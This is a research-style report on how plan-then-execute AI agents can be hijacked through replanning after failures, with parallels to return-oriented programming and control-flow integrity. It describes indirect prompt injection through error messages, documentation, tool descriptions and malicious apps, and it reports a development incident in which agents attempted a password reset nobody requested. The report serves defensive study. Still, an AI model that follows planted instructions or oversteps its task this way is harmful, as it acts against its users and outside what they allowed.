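# Replanning after failures as an attack surface for plan-then-execute AI agents

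## How plan-then-execute agents plan, act and replan

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent combines a language model with software that can act on the model's output, for example by searching the web, reading a mailbox, querying a database or running a program. Each of these abilities is called a tool. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the next request to the model includes the whole conversation so far, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) describe in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. The text of this conversation is the only information the model has about what its calls did, including whether they failed.

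The history mixes text from several authors. The user wrote the request, the developer wrote the standing instructions, the model wrote its own earlier output, and strangers may have written whatever the tools brought back. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that outsiders can exploit this mixture. They named the attack indirect prompt injection: someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself and can put the instructions in a web page that a search will retrieve, an email that an assistant will process, or code in a public repository. In one test, web page text that human readers couldn't see affected the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser sidebar. The researchers explained that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

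### Acting step by step and planning ahead

How far planted text can redirect an agent depends on what the agent still has to decide after reading it. In one of the most common designs, ReAct, that is nearly everything. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between thoughts (reasoning in plain language), actions (tool calls) and observations (what the tools returned). At step $t$ the agent picks its action $a_t$ on the basis of the context

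$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$,

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an earlier action, with the thoughts added to the same sequence. An agent of this kind needs no special machinery for changing course, since any thought can adjust the plan after a disappointing observation. With one or two worked examples in its prompt, ReAct beat earlier trained methods by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based game, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It also got stuck at times, generating the same thoughts and actions over and over. The security consequence can be read off the formula. If $o_3$ contains a planted instruction, then $o_3$ is part of the input to $a_3$, to $a_4$ and to every action after that.

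In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) divide a plan-then-execute agent into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a capable language model, turns the user's request into a series of steps before the agent reads any untrusted data. The executor then carries out the steps. The plan may be a numbered list in plain language, a structured data file, or a graph that records which steps depend on which. The executor may be a few lines of code that map steps to function calls, a smaller model, or a complete ReAct agent that handles one step at a time. The split saves money on long tasks because the expensive model runs once instead of before every action, though the user waits longer for the first action. It also has a security rationale. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser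 and colleagues (2025) explain that text arriving after planning cannot add a tool call to the plan. This assumes that the plan isn't revised during execution.

### From task to revised plan

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plan that breaks without any attack. A user asks a data-analysis agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing API and plot the trend. (An API lets one program request data from another, at addresses called endpoints.) The billing service's operator has retired the endpoint that the agent plans to use. The loop then runs as follows.

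1. The user states the task. The planner reads that request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, which comes from whoever built the tool.
2. The planner writes the plan: request the invoices from `/v1/invoices`, then plot them. At this point it has read no invoice, web page or server reply.
3. The executor makes the call. The planner reads nothing new.
4. The billing server answers. Had the call worked, the answer would have held invoice data, which a strict design passes to the plotting step without showing it to the planner. Instead the server returns "410 Gone", a standard web status code for a resource that no longer exists. The server's operator chose that code and wrote any explanation that comes with it.
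5. The agent's software gives the planner a failure report. This may be the bare code, the server's full message, or an account from another model that has read the message. Unless it is the bare code, its content comes from the server's operator, directly or at one remove.
6. The planner reads the task, its old plan and the failure report, and replaces the steps that remain. In Xiang and colleagues' telling, a useful agent would consult the updated documentation, switch to the new endpoint, `/v2/invoices/search`, and change the code that interprets the response. The people who wrote the documentation have now contributed to the plan as well.

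Replanning means changing the uncompleted steps in this way after execution has begun. Repeating the failed call is not replanning, because the plan stays the same.

### Replanning in working designs

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a loop that runs a re-planner after every step. The re-planner is a language-model call that receives the original objective, the original plan, and the executed steps with their outcomes. It then continues with the existing plan, writes a new one, or ends the task as complete. They describe how to build the loop in LangGraph, a software library that represents an agent as a graph of functions, with one node each for planning, execution and replanning. The objective comes from the user and the plan from the planner, but the outcomes are largely tool output. Because the re-planner runs after every step, it reads this output even when no step has failed.

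Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is a Microsoft system of five agents. An Orchestrator plans and instructs four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes programs and one runs them. Before any worker acts, the Orchestrator fills in a "task ledger" with the facts it has, the facts it must look up or derive, and some educated guesses, and then writes a plan in plain language. At every step after that, it checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, then decides which agent should go next and with what instruction. A counter goes up whenever these checks point to a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator stops delegating, considers what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their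 contexts and start on the new plan.

This is a loose kind of plan-then-execute, because Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly. The Orchestrator reads the workers' reports, including the browser agent's descriptions of web pages, when it answers its five questions. Outside text can therefore affect the next instruction even when nothing has gone wrong, and after a stall it can affect the whole plan. The full Orchestrator does seem to help, since performance on a benchmark of general assistant tasks fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simple coordinator that only picked which agent went next. But this change removed the plan, progress tracking and loop detection together, so the result doesn't show how much replanning alone contributes.

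They also report an incident during development that involved no attacker. A misconfiguration kept the agents from logging in to a test website. Their repeated attempts got the account suspended, and they then tried to recover by resetting its password, though nobody had asked for a reset.

Other systems differ in how much of the plan they can change after a failure. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a web agent that writes its whole plan as a program in a single model call. If an error occurs, a repair component observes, reasons and acts in a loop and may change the plan, so after a failure the agent works much like a ReAct agent. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the executor marks the part of the plan that needs repair and supplies feedback, and the planner rewrites only that part. *Magentic-UI* (2025) sends the agent back to its planning phase and requires the user's approval for the new plan.

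### Why a plan needs to change

Xiang and colleagues point out that if its plan cannot change, the sales agent may repeat the same failing call and never finish. The original plan could include a branch for this, such as looking up the documentation if the call fails. They grant that branches help with a few foreseeable failures, but their other case shows why they don't expect branches to be enough. A user asks a coding agent to run a program's unit tests (small automatic checks on its parts) and fix any failures. The agent can plan in advance to run the tests, read the log and patch the code, but the patch depends on what the log contains. One failure might come from an off-by-one boundary check, and another from two parts of the program interfering with each other's timing, which could take a substantial rewrite to fix. Each patch also changes the results of the next run. Nobody can list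 all of those branches beforehand, and an attacker who controls the signal that selects a branch may be able to choose which one the agent takes.

This argument rests on worked examples in a position paper, and it doesn't establish how often real tasks need replanning. In AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for prompt injection, only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan or of security policy. Xiang and colleagues consider this a defect of the benchmark, because such test suites consist mostly of tasks with three or four steps in environments where little goes wrong. They are probably right about general-purpose agents. A developer whose agent only does short, routine tasks could decide from the same figure to leave replanning out.

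Where an agent does replan, the triggers differ in who wrote the text that the planner reads.

When a tool fails, the right response depends on the error. Woo and colleagues give three examples: a server that is temporarily unavailable (code 503), where repeating the call may work; an edit with a required value left empty, where the agent must change the call; and a refusal for lack of an access token (code 403), where repeating the call won't help. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined failed runs of agents with unreliable tools and found that in 48.6% of them the agent kept calling tools intensively after the first error without recovering. Tools can also fail without reporting an error. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), when faults returned partial data, agents made up an answer in as many as 38% of cases, typically because they accepted the bad data at first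 sight. Such a failure triggers no replanning, because the planner has no sign that a step went wrong. When a tool does report an error, whoever runs or built the tool usually wrote the report.

A call can fail because a rule denies it. In the architecture that Xiang and colleagues propose, the agent has a policy alongside its plan, and a separate component approves or blocks each action. A refusal goes back to the executor and can lead to a new plan. For example, if the policy lets a debugging agent read the source code and run tests, but the evidence of a crash turns out to be in a log file on the production system, the agent cannot continue until the plan or the policy changes. The refusal is easier to trust than a message from an outside server because it comes from the agent's own software, but if it quotes the blocked call, it may repeat values that came from untrusted data.

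New information may make the plan unsuitable even when every tool has worked. The failing unit tests are an example, because the test command ran correctly and its output determines the next step. Software cannot always distinguish this case from a broken tool, because a test run with failures commonly ends with the same kind of non-zero exit code as a crash. Woo and colleagues class such codes as ambiguous, with no single correct response. The test output can contain text from anyone whose code writes to the log, which can include developers of outside libraries.

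### The text that recovery depends on

A planner sometimes needs to read text written by outsiders to recover from a failure. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how much the wording of error messages affects recovery. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers replayed benchmark tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different error messages. The wording mattered a great deal when the cause lay outside the call, but hardly at all when the fault lay in the agent's own call, such as a missing field. In the latter case, recovery stayed within four percentage points of what a bare "Operation failed." achieved.

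| Failure | Text returned to the agent | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | Cause only | 0% |
| Missing permission | Cause, plus the name of the login tool | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | "Operation failed." | 59% |
| Rate limit reached | Cause, plus "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit reached | Cause, plus the name of the call to repeat | 88% |
| Expired login | Cause only | 82% |
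| Expired login | Cause, plus a terminal command the agent could not run | 45% |

The models largely followed the message. When it gave a terminal command the agent could not use, most of the unsuccessful runs stopped, even though the agent had a working login tool. With this message, the recovery rate of GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, fell from 75% to 6%. These agents chose their actions one at a time, so the figures apply to a separate planner only by analogy. But the retired billing endpoint resembles the failures where the message's wording mattered, because the agent cannot work out the new address from its own call.

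Error messages often include such instructions. In 150 widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, Xu and Wu found 3,001 error messages, of which 949 included a next step for the caller. An agent's developer cannot rewrite the messages of other people's servers. An accepted MCP proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, has servers return input validation errors in a form that reaches the model, so that it can correct its call and retry.

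Every message in Xu and Wu's experiment was written in good faith, but an attacker who controls a tool or a worker agent can write such messages too. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious worker that controls what it returns and when. The sales agent needs an address that is in neither the user's request nor its first plan, so it has to get it from the server's message or from documentation. If an attacker wrote either one, the attacker's text reaches the planner just as it is about to rewrite the remaining steps. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox because the feedback that lets an agent recover also lets untrusted data influence its plan, so the agent needs a reliable way to tell a harmless correction from a malicious one.

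## Return-oriented programming, control-flow integrity and the limits of coarse checks

Ordinary programs have a related problem, because they keep their working data in the same memory as values that determine what they do next. An attacker who changes the right value can choose the program's next step. Security researchers have worked for more than two decades on checks that allow only legitimate steps, and they have also broken many of those checks. Much of what they learned applies to agents, whose plans also fix in advance which steps can follow which.

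### From injected code to reused code

A program consists largely of functions, which are blocks of code that other code can call. When function A calls function B, the processor saves the return address, the location in A where it should resume after B finishes, in a part of memory called the stack. B ends with a return instruction, which makes the processor fetch that address and continue there. B's working data is on the same stack. Programs in languages such as C often don't check whether an input fits in the space set aside for it, so an overlong input can overwrite the return address. When B finishes, the processor then continues at whatever address the new value specifies.

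Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides such an attack into two tasks. The attacker has to divert the program from its normal course, then make it do what the attacker wants. For years attackers managed the second by putting their own machine code into the input and pointing the return address at it. Operating-system developers and chip makers responded with a rule known as W⊕X, under which a program can write to a region of memory or run code from it, but never both. Input always arrives in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. By 2007 OpenBSD, Windows and a widely known Linux patch all had some version of the rule, and AMD and Intel processors had built-in support for it.

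W⊕X reduced the number of useful places to point the return address, but left the address itself as exposed as before. Attackers turned to code the program had already loaded, mainly functions in the standard C library. Defenders considered this risk tolerable because they believed that attackers could only run one library function after another, with no branches or loops, and that the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions.

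Shacham showed that both reasons were wrong. His technique, return-oriented programming (ROP), runs fragments of existing code and calls no functions. Each fragment is often just two or three instructions long and ends in a return instruction. Because every return fetches its destination from the stack, an attacker who controls the stack controls the order in which the fragments run. Together they can carry out any computation, including branches and loops, and W⊕X does not block them because each fragment is legitimate code.

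Many of the fragments are instructions that no programmer or compiler intended. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length and follow one another without gaps, which Shacham compares to English written without spaces or punctuation. A processor that starts reading one byte late can find a different but valid instruction, just as a reader can find "dress" inside "address". Shacham tested a single version of one C library and proposed as a thesis that any large enough body of x86 code contains enough fragments. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later paper that replaced the original, extended the technique to SPARC, a very different processor design whose instructions all have the same length, which showed that the attack doesn't depend on the peculiarities of x86.

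### Control-flow integrity

If an attacker can do anything with existing code, a defence has to restrict the order in which that code runs. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed such a defence two years before Shacham's paper. Control-flow integrity (CFI) requires a program's execution to follow a path through a control-flow graph determined ahead of time. Each node of the graph is a block of instructions, and an edge from one block to another means the second may run directly after the first. In the paper's experiments, a tool derived the graph from the program's machine code.

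Let $E$ be the set of edges. A run that passes through blocks $b_0, b_1, \ldots, b_n$ satisfies CFI if

$(b_i, b_{i+1}) \in E$ for every $i$ from $0$ to $n-1$.

The condition covers one step at a time, so a run can satisfy it even if no normal run would take those steps in that order.

Most instructions have a fixed destination, which a tool can check once before the program starts. The rest are computed transfers, where the program works out the destination as it runs. These include returns and calls through a function pointer, which is a stored address of a function. Abadi and colleagues put a numeric label at each permitted destination and a short check before each computed transfer. The check stops the program if the destination doesn't have the expected label.

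They assumed a very strong attacker, who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. In their formal model this attacker is one extra rule for how the machine can change state:

$(M_c, M_d, R, pc) \rightarrow (M_c, M_d', R, pc)$

Here $M_c$ is the memory that holds code, $M_d$ the memory that holds data, $R$ the contents of the processor registers and $pc$ the address of the current instruction. The new data memory $M_d'$ can be anything. The full rule also lets the attacker change most registers. For a simplified machine, they proved that a program with the right labels and checks stays on its graph whatever the attacker does. The proof assumes that the bit patterns used as labels appear nowhere else in the code, that the program cannot modify its own code, and that it cannot run data as code.

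The checks made a set of standard benchmark programs 16% slower on average and 45% slower at worst. None of the attacks in a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests succeeded against them. Abadi and colleagues also examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped most of them. It would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which exploited a mistake in how a program interpreted its input and made the program launch a command shell. The program never left its control-flow graph, because it normally launched other programs.

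### How merged targets admit unintended paths

The protection depends on how closely the graph matches what the program does. For example, a small program might have three call sites, places where it calls a function through a stored address.

| Call site | Functions it calls in normal use | Functions it can reach if all share one label |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | `open`, `print` | All five |
| Sorting routine | `less_than`, `greater_than` | All five |
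| Account closure | `delete_all` | All five |

With a separate label for each group, the graph has five edges. If the developer gives every function the same label, each of the three call sites can reach each of the five functions, which makes 15 edges. No normal run takes the ten extra edges. An attacker who changes the address stored for the sorting routine can make the program call `delete_all` instead, and the check will pass because the label is correct. CFI with merged labels like this is called coarse CFI.

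Developers merge labels partly for speed, since comparing one label is quicker than comparing several. The precise graph may also be unknown, because working out every function that a stored address might refer to is often infeasible, especially without the source code. Developers also have reason to err toward extra edges, because a missing edge that the program needs will crash it for ordinary users, while an extra edge causes no trouble until someone attacks.

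Abadi and colleagues discussed ways to keep the graph precise, such as duplicating a function so that each copy has its own set of destinations. They also thought that a version with only one or two labels would still provide significant guarantees, because it prevents the jumps into the middle of functions that some attacks need. Several later teams built systems on that expectation.

### Shadow stacks

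Even a graph with no merged targets cannot catch every corrupted return. Suppose functions A and C both call function B. The graph needs edges from the end of B back to both A and C, because each is correct some of the time. If A calls B and an attacker changes the return address so that B returns to C, CFI does not detect the attack, because the edges from A to B and from B to C are both permitted. No normal run would follow one directly after the other. More labels would not help, since the correct destination depends on which function made the most recent call, and a fixed graph does not record that.

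A shadow stack keeps the record by storing a second copy of the return address at each call, in memory that the attacker cannot write to. At each return, the program compares the two copies or just uses the protected one. In the example, B can then return only to A. Precise CFI alone would allow a return to A or C, and the usual coarse rule would allow a return to any point that follows a call anywhere in the program.

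Abadi and colleagues also built a shadow stack, and using it with their control-flow integrity checks slowed the benchmarks by 21% on average. Many later designs left out the shadow stack to run faster.

### Tests of coarse checks

By 2014 several research teams had published CFI systems that worked on commercial software without its source code and slowed it only slightly. These systems relied on a few labels or on rules of thumb. Measurements showed that such a system blocked more than 98% of the destinations an attacker could otherwise reach. That year, Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues asked in *Out Of Control* whether the remaining destinations were enough for an attack.

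Göktaş and colleagues targeted CCFIR, the strictest of the designs they examined. It uses three labels: one for the starts of functions, one for return points in ordinary functions and one for return points in security-sensitive functions. An attacker can use a code fragment only if it begins at the start of a function or directly after a call. Such fragments tend to be longer and have more side effects than those used in ordinary ROP, which makes an attack harder to build. They still produced a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 that followed these rules, with non-executable memory and randomized code placement both enabled.

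To find out whether the browser was a special case, the researchers counted fragments in six widely used Windows applications, including Firefox, Adobe Reader and Word. Each contained more than 300,000 fragments that the rules permitted, even excluding those with branches. A count of candidate fragments is weaker evidence than a working attack, and the researchers built only one. Far fewer fragments led to sensitive system functions, and the researchers suggested that a defence might remove those routes altogether.

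Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014), in *Stitching the Gadgets*, covered more defences and gave the attacker less code to use. They examined five systems, including Microsoft's security tool EMET. Some of these look for signs of ROP, such as a long series of very short fragments, rather than following a graph. Davi and colleagues combined the strictest setting of every rule into a single policy tougher than any of the five systems. They then showed that fragments from one 848-kilobyte Windows library, which nearly every major Windows program loads, were enough for arbitrary computation. They also adapted existing attacks on Adobe Reader and a media player to get past the defences.

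Stricter thresholds would not have made the rules of thumb work. kBouncer, one of the five systems, had already raised 975 false alarms at around its recommended threshold when its designers tested it with checks on every function call. Legitimate programs sometimes behave much like attacks, so a rule that catches more attacks also blocks more legitimate activity.

The developers of these defences had claimed that coarse rules were enough to stop ROP, but Davi and colleagues note that none had produced evidence for this. *Losing Control*, by Conti, Crane and colleagues, later listed as a core finding of a decade of CFI research that coarse rules permit arbitrary computation because they allow paths that the original program doesn't contain.

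### Why a 99% reduction can leave enough

Designers of CFI systems often summed up their results with a measure called average indirect target reduction (AIR). If a program has $n$ computed transfers, the $j$-th of which may go to the set of destinations $T_j$, and $S$ is the number of destinations available without CFI, then

$\text{AIR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|T_j|}{S}$.

Suppose the toy program above has 1,000 possible destinations. With one shared label, each call site can reach five of them, so AIR is 99.5%. With the precise graph, the three call sites can reach two, two and one, so AIR is about 99.8%. The scores are almost the same, even though the shared label lets the sorting routine delete everything and the precise graph prevents it.

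*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) describes three problems with such figures. An average can hide a single transfer with very many surplus destinations. It also counts all destinations equally, however useful they are to an attacker. And a percentage doesn't show how many destinations remain. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, a 99% reduction leaves about 100,000 possible destinations, while a ROP attack needs only a handful of good ones.

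Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on a deliberately small program with a typical flaw. A coarse policy, stricter than several published ones, cut the permitted destinations from 1,850,580 to 19,611 and the usable fragments from 128,929 to 1,462. Its AIR was 99.06%, yet five of the remaining fragments were enough to achieve every goal they had set for the attacker, including running arbitrary code. They recommend such a program as a first test for any CFI system. A system that fails the test is insecure, but one that passes may still fail on larger programs, which contain more code an attacker can use.

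### Attacks that stay within a precise graph

Carlini and colleagues examined whether a better graph would prevent such attacks by considering the best one possible. In what they call fully precise static CFI, the graph contains an edge if and only if some harmless run of the program uses it, and removing any edge would break the program. They know of no way to build such a system, so they checked by hand that every step of their attacks also occurs in normal use. They assume an attacker who can write anything to the program's memory, but only at one moment.

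They named the resulting attacks control-flow bending. The attacker may change where the program goes, as long as each step follows an edge of the graph. The researchers looked at a known flaw in each of six programs and asked whether it still gives an attacker control of memory when CFI is in place, and whether an attacker who controls memory can then run arbitrary code.

| Program | Flaw gives control of memory | Arbitrary code, precise CFI only | Arbitrary code, with a shadow stack |
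|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (document viewer) | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL (database client) | Not tested | Yes | No |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that powerful attacks remain possible in five of the six cases. The exception is Apache, where CFI made the flaw useless to an attacker. The five include Xpdf and MySQL, where they could not reproduce the published attack and assumed that an attacker could control memory. In three programs, they worked from a real flaw through to its consequences. The evidence for shadow stacks is clearer, since adding one prevented arbitrary code execution in half of the programs.

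How much CFI helps depends heavily on what a program can do in normal use. The part of nginx that handles requests from the internet never launches other programs; a separate master process does that. Carlini and colleagues believe that, with a shadow stack in place, no permitted path leads from the exposed part to the code that launches programs. In smbclient, by contrast, an interpreter accepts commands and passes them to a file server. An attacker who controls smbclient's memory can issue any command the user could, using only the program's normal steps. The researchers judged CFI to be essentially useless for this program.

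In a data-only attack, as Carlini and colleagues define it, the program executes the same sequence of instructions as in some harmless run, and only the values differ. Wireshark, for example, can save recorded network traffic to a file. If an attacker replaces the stored file name just before the user clicks "save", the program performs an ordinary save but overwrites a file of the attacker's choosing. The control-flow graph records which instructions may follow which, not what a file name should be. A more precise graph would not stop the attack, because the program needs every edge the attack uses.

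A related attack changes a value that the program uses to make a decision, such as a flag that marks the current user as an administrator. The program then takes the administrator's branch, which is in the graph because real administrators use it. Researchers demonstrated practical attacks on such data as early as 2005, and in 2016 Hu and colleagues showed that in some programs attacks on data alone can perform arbitrary computation. A defence against these attacks has to protect the data itself. Carlini and colleagues suggest combining CFI with checks on the integrity of data that reaches powerful functions. Broader protection can slow programs a lot. SoftBound, which prevents C programs from writing outside the memory set aside for each piece of data, slowed them by 67%.

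### What processors and compilers enforce now

CFI has since moved from research prototypes into widely used products. Compilers can add the checks, and some processors carry them out in hardware.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Intel shadow stack | Returns | The caller recorded in the protected copy |
| Arm pointer authentication | Signed addresses, typically return addresses | Addresses whose signature is valid in the current context |
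| Intel indirect branch tracking | Computed calls and jumps | Any marked landing point |
| Arm branch target identification | Computed calls and jumps | Any marked landing point |
| Windows Control Flow Guard | Computed calls | Any address on the process's list of valid targets |
| CFI in the Clang compiler | Computed calls | Functions or methods of a matching type |

Returns are now checked closely, at least where a shadow stack is active, but most checks on calls and jumps are coarse. Intel's and Arm's landing points work like the single shared label in the toy program, and Control Flow Guard uses the same list of allowed targets for every call site in a process. Clang's type checks are finer, but they still allow one function to be swapped for another that takes the same kinds of values, as `open` and `delete_all` might well do in the toy program.

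These mechanisms protect a program only if its developers compile it with the right options and, for the hardware features, if the operating system supports them. Microsoft has built the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) with Control Flow Guard since 2017, and Google has shipped Android with a kernel built with Clang's CFI since 2018.

A shadow stack also works only if an attacker cannot alter the memory that holds it. This is hardest to ensure inside the kernel, where an attacker may be able to read and write almost anything. Aulnette and Jullian (2025), in *Windows Kernel Shadow Stack Mitigation*, describe how Windows uses virtualization to address this. A more privileged layer of software runs beneath the kernel and controls access to the shadow stack, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory still cannot alter it.

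### When an error changes the path

Shadow stacks rely on functions returning in reverse call order, and handling an error can break that order. In languages such as C++, a function that meets a problem it cannot deal with can raise an exception. Support code called the unwinder then searches back through the stack for a caller that has a handler for that kind of error. It abandons the functions in between and continues at the handler, which may be many calls back.

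A strict shadow stack would treat this as an attack, because the next return wouldn't match the latest entry. The usual solution is to discard entries until one matches and stop the program only if none does. An attacker can then make the program skip back to an earlier caller but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, cannot send it anywhere else.

*Let Me Unwind That For You* (Duta, Freyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious gap. Shadow stacks and similar protections check for a corrupted return address when the function returns. If the program raises an exception first, the function never reaches its return instruction and the check never runs. The unwinder still reads the corrupted stack to work out which handler should take over. The program's own recovery code then diverts execution using information the attacker supplied, much as a planner might when it revises a plan around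 a hostile failure report.

A shadow stack can work correctly throughout such an attack and still not prevent it. Protecting a function's normal return is therefore not enough if an error makes the function exit by another path that relies on the same unprotected data.

### Programs that write code while they run

CFI also assumes that the graph is complete before the program starts, which is impossible for some programs. A web browser, for example, compiles frequently used parts of a page's scripts into machine code as it runs them, a technique called just-in-time compilation. A graph drawn up in advance has no nodes for this code.

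Just-in-time compilation makes all three assumptions in Abadi and colleagues' proof harder to satisfy. New code might happen to contain the bit pattern of a valid label, the compiler has to write code into memory while the program is running, and the processor later runs what was first written as data. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty but thought most software was static enough to avoid it. Even an extensible program such as the Apache web server has a configuration file that lists its possible modules before it starts.

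A CFI system for a program that generates code as it runs has to extend the control-flow graph to cover the new code. Forbidding jumps into that code would make it useless, and exempting it from checks would give attackers an unguarded area to target. RockJIT, which Niu and Tan introduced in 2014, extends the graph in this way for just-in-time compilers.

The update itself then needs protection. An attacker who can influence which edges it adds doesn't have to break the checks, because the checks will enforce whatever the graph now permits. New code must be verified before it becomes executable, and the program must not be able to alter it afterwards. Adding nodes for new code shouldn't give old code any destinations it doesn't need. A check that runs during an update must use either the old graph or the new one, never a mixture.

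In Abadi and colleagues' original design, the tool that adds labels and checks to a program is large and complicated, and may contain mistakes. A separate, much simpler verifier therefore inspects the rewritten program when it loads and confirms that the labels and checks are in place. The guarantee depends only on this verifier. A system that extends its graph could verify each new piece of code in the same way.

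*Lockdown* (2014) handles an easier version of the problem, in which a program loads existing libraries as it runs. It builds the graph during execution from information supplied by a trusted loader, the component that brings libraries into memory and connects them to the program. One library may call a function in another only if the second library offers it for outside use and the first has declared that it needs it. The graph therefore grows according to declarations that the libraries' developers made beforehand.

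A web page's script comes with no such declarations. A verifier can establish that the code compiled from the script stays within the edges it has received and cannot jump into the middle of the browser's own functions. These checks don't establish whether the script should be doing what it does within those edges, and an attacker may have written it.

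## What a fixed plan protects, leaves open and costs

An agent that never revises its plan is like a program whose control-flow graph is complete before it runs. Nothing a tool returns can add a tool call to such an agent's plan, a guarantee that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe as a form of control-flow integrity. The guarantee doesn't cover the user's request, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious web page can still bring an injection into the planning step.

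Their example is an assistant that can read and write both a mailbox and a calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the planner writes two calls:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

A model fills in the blank after the agent has read the calendar. Suppose an attacker wrote the description of one of today's meetings. The agent will still make only these two calls, and the email will still go to John Doe, because the plan fixed his address before the agent opened the calendar. But the body of the email depends on the calendar's contents, so the attacker can change it at will. The boss might receive a false schedule from the user's real address.

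The protection also depends on how precisely the plan describes each step. The calls above leave a single value open. But if a ReAct agent carries out a step such as "handle the invoice", text in the invoice can influence every tool call the agent makes during that step.

### Hiding tool results from the planner

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. It uses a privileged model to plan and use tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read untrusted data. The privileged model never reads that data. Ordinary software called an orchestrator connects the two models and stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables.

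Suppose the agent has to find an email address in a document and send a message to that address. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the orchestrator stores it as `$VAR$`. The privileged model then issues a call to email `$VAR$` without seeing its contents, and the orchestrator inserts the address when it executes the call. Planted text in the document never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the tools, but it can still manipulate the quarantined model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

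A dual LLM agent can still choose its calls one at a time, as long as the privileged model sees only variable names. In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes the whole task as a program before any step runs. For the calendar request, the program has three lines: read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the result, and email the formatted text to John Doe. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can do more than a plain list of steps.

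CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system of this kind. An interpreter runs the planner's program and checks tool calls against security policies based on where each value came from. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the plan depends only on the user's task and never changes, which amounts to removing the feedback loop from their own architecture. They also show how hard it is to write one policy for every task. CaMeL's rule for sending money requires, roughly, that the recipient come from the user. This would block a user's request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account details are in the email. The rule would also allow a payment to a friend for flowers even if a malicious web page had inflated the price, because it restricts the recipient and not the amount.

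### Planning without reading tool descriptions

These designs trust tool descriptions, which the planner reads before it writes the plan. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who built one of the apps installed on the user's device and so controls its description as well as its output. The paper demonstrates the danger on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. A user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps. The malicious app's description included an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner followed it.

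ACE prevents this by planning in two stages. An abstract planner receives only the user's request. Its input doesn't include the installed apps, so it invents the ones it needs, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. For a request to summarize a file, it might invent `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer` and write a short program that passes the output of the first to the second. A concrete planner then looks for an installed app to replace each invented one. It evaluates each pairing separately, so one app's description cannot affect whether another app is chosen, and the final program must keep the abstract program's structure. Before anything runs, ACE also checks that the plan won't send private data to an app without clearance for it.

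In the fare example, a malicious app returned a sentence during execution that told the system to report a normal price for that app and an inflated one for its competitor. IsolateGPT's model repeated those prices to the user. ACE required a number, so it reported a type error for the malicious app and gave the correct fare from the other one. The message never reached a planner, and the failed step didn't stop the rest of the program.

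In the 2026 conference version, the researchers report that no attacker's app ran in any of the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, attackers' apps ran three times, each time because the app suited the user's request. Utility is harder to judge from the InjecAgent cases. With GPT-4o, ACE ran the expected app in 84% of them, but the apps were simple simulations and nobody checked whether their output was correct. In a more demanding test with multi-step tasks, in which the final results were checked, ACE got 80% to 100% of the tasks right, depending on the set of tools.

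### Comparing agents with ordinary software

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of agents. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted data cannot change the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. A dual LLM design with a fixed plan provides control-flow integrity but leaves data flow unprotected unless it also has policies like CaMeL's.

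Research on ordinary software shows the same division. The table marks which comparisons researchers have published and which are inferred from how the two kinds of system work.

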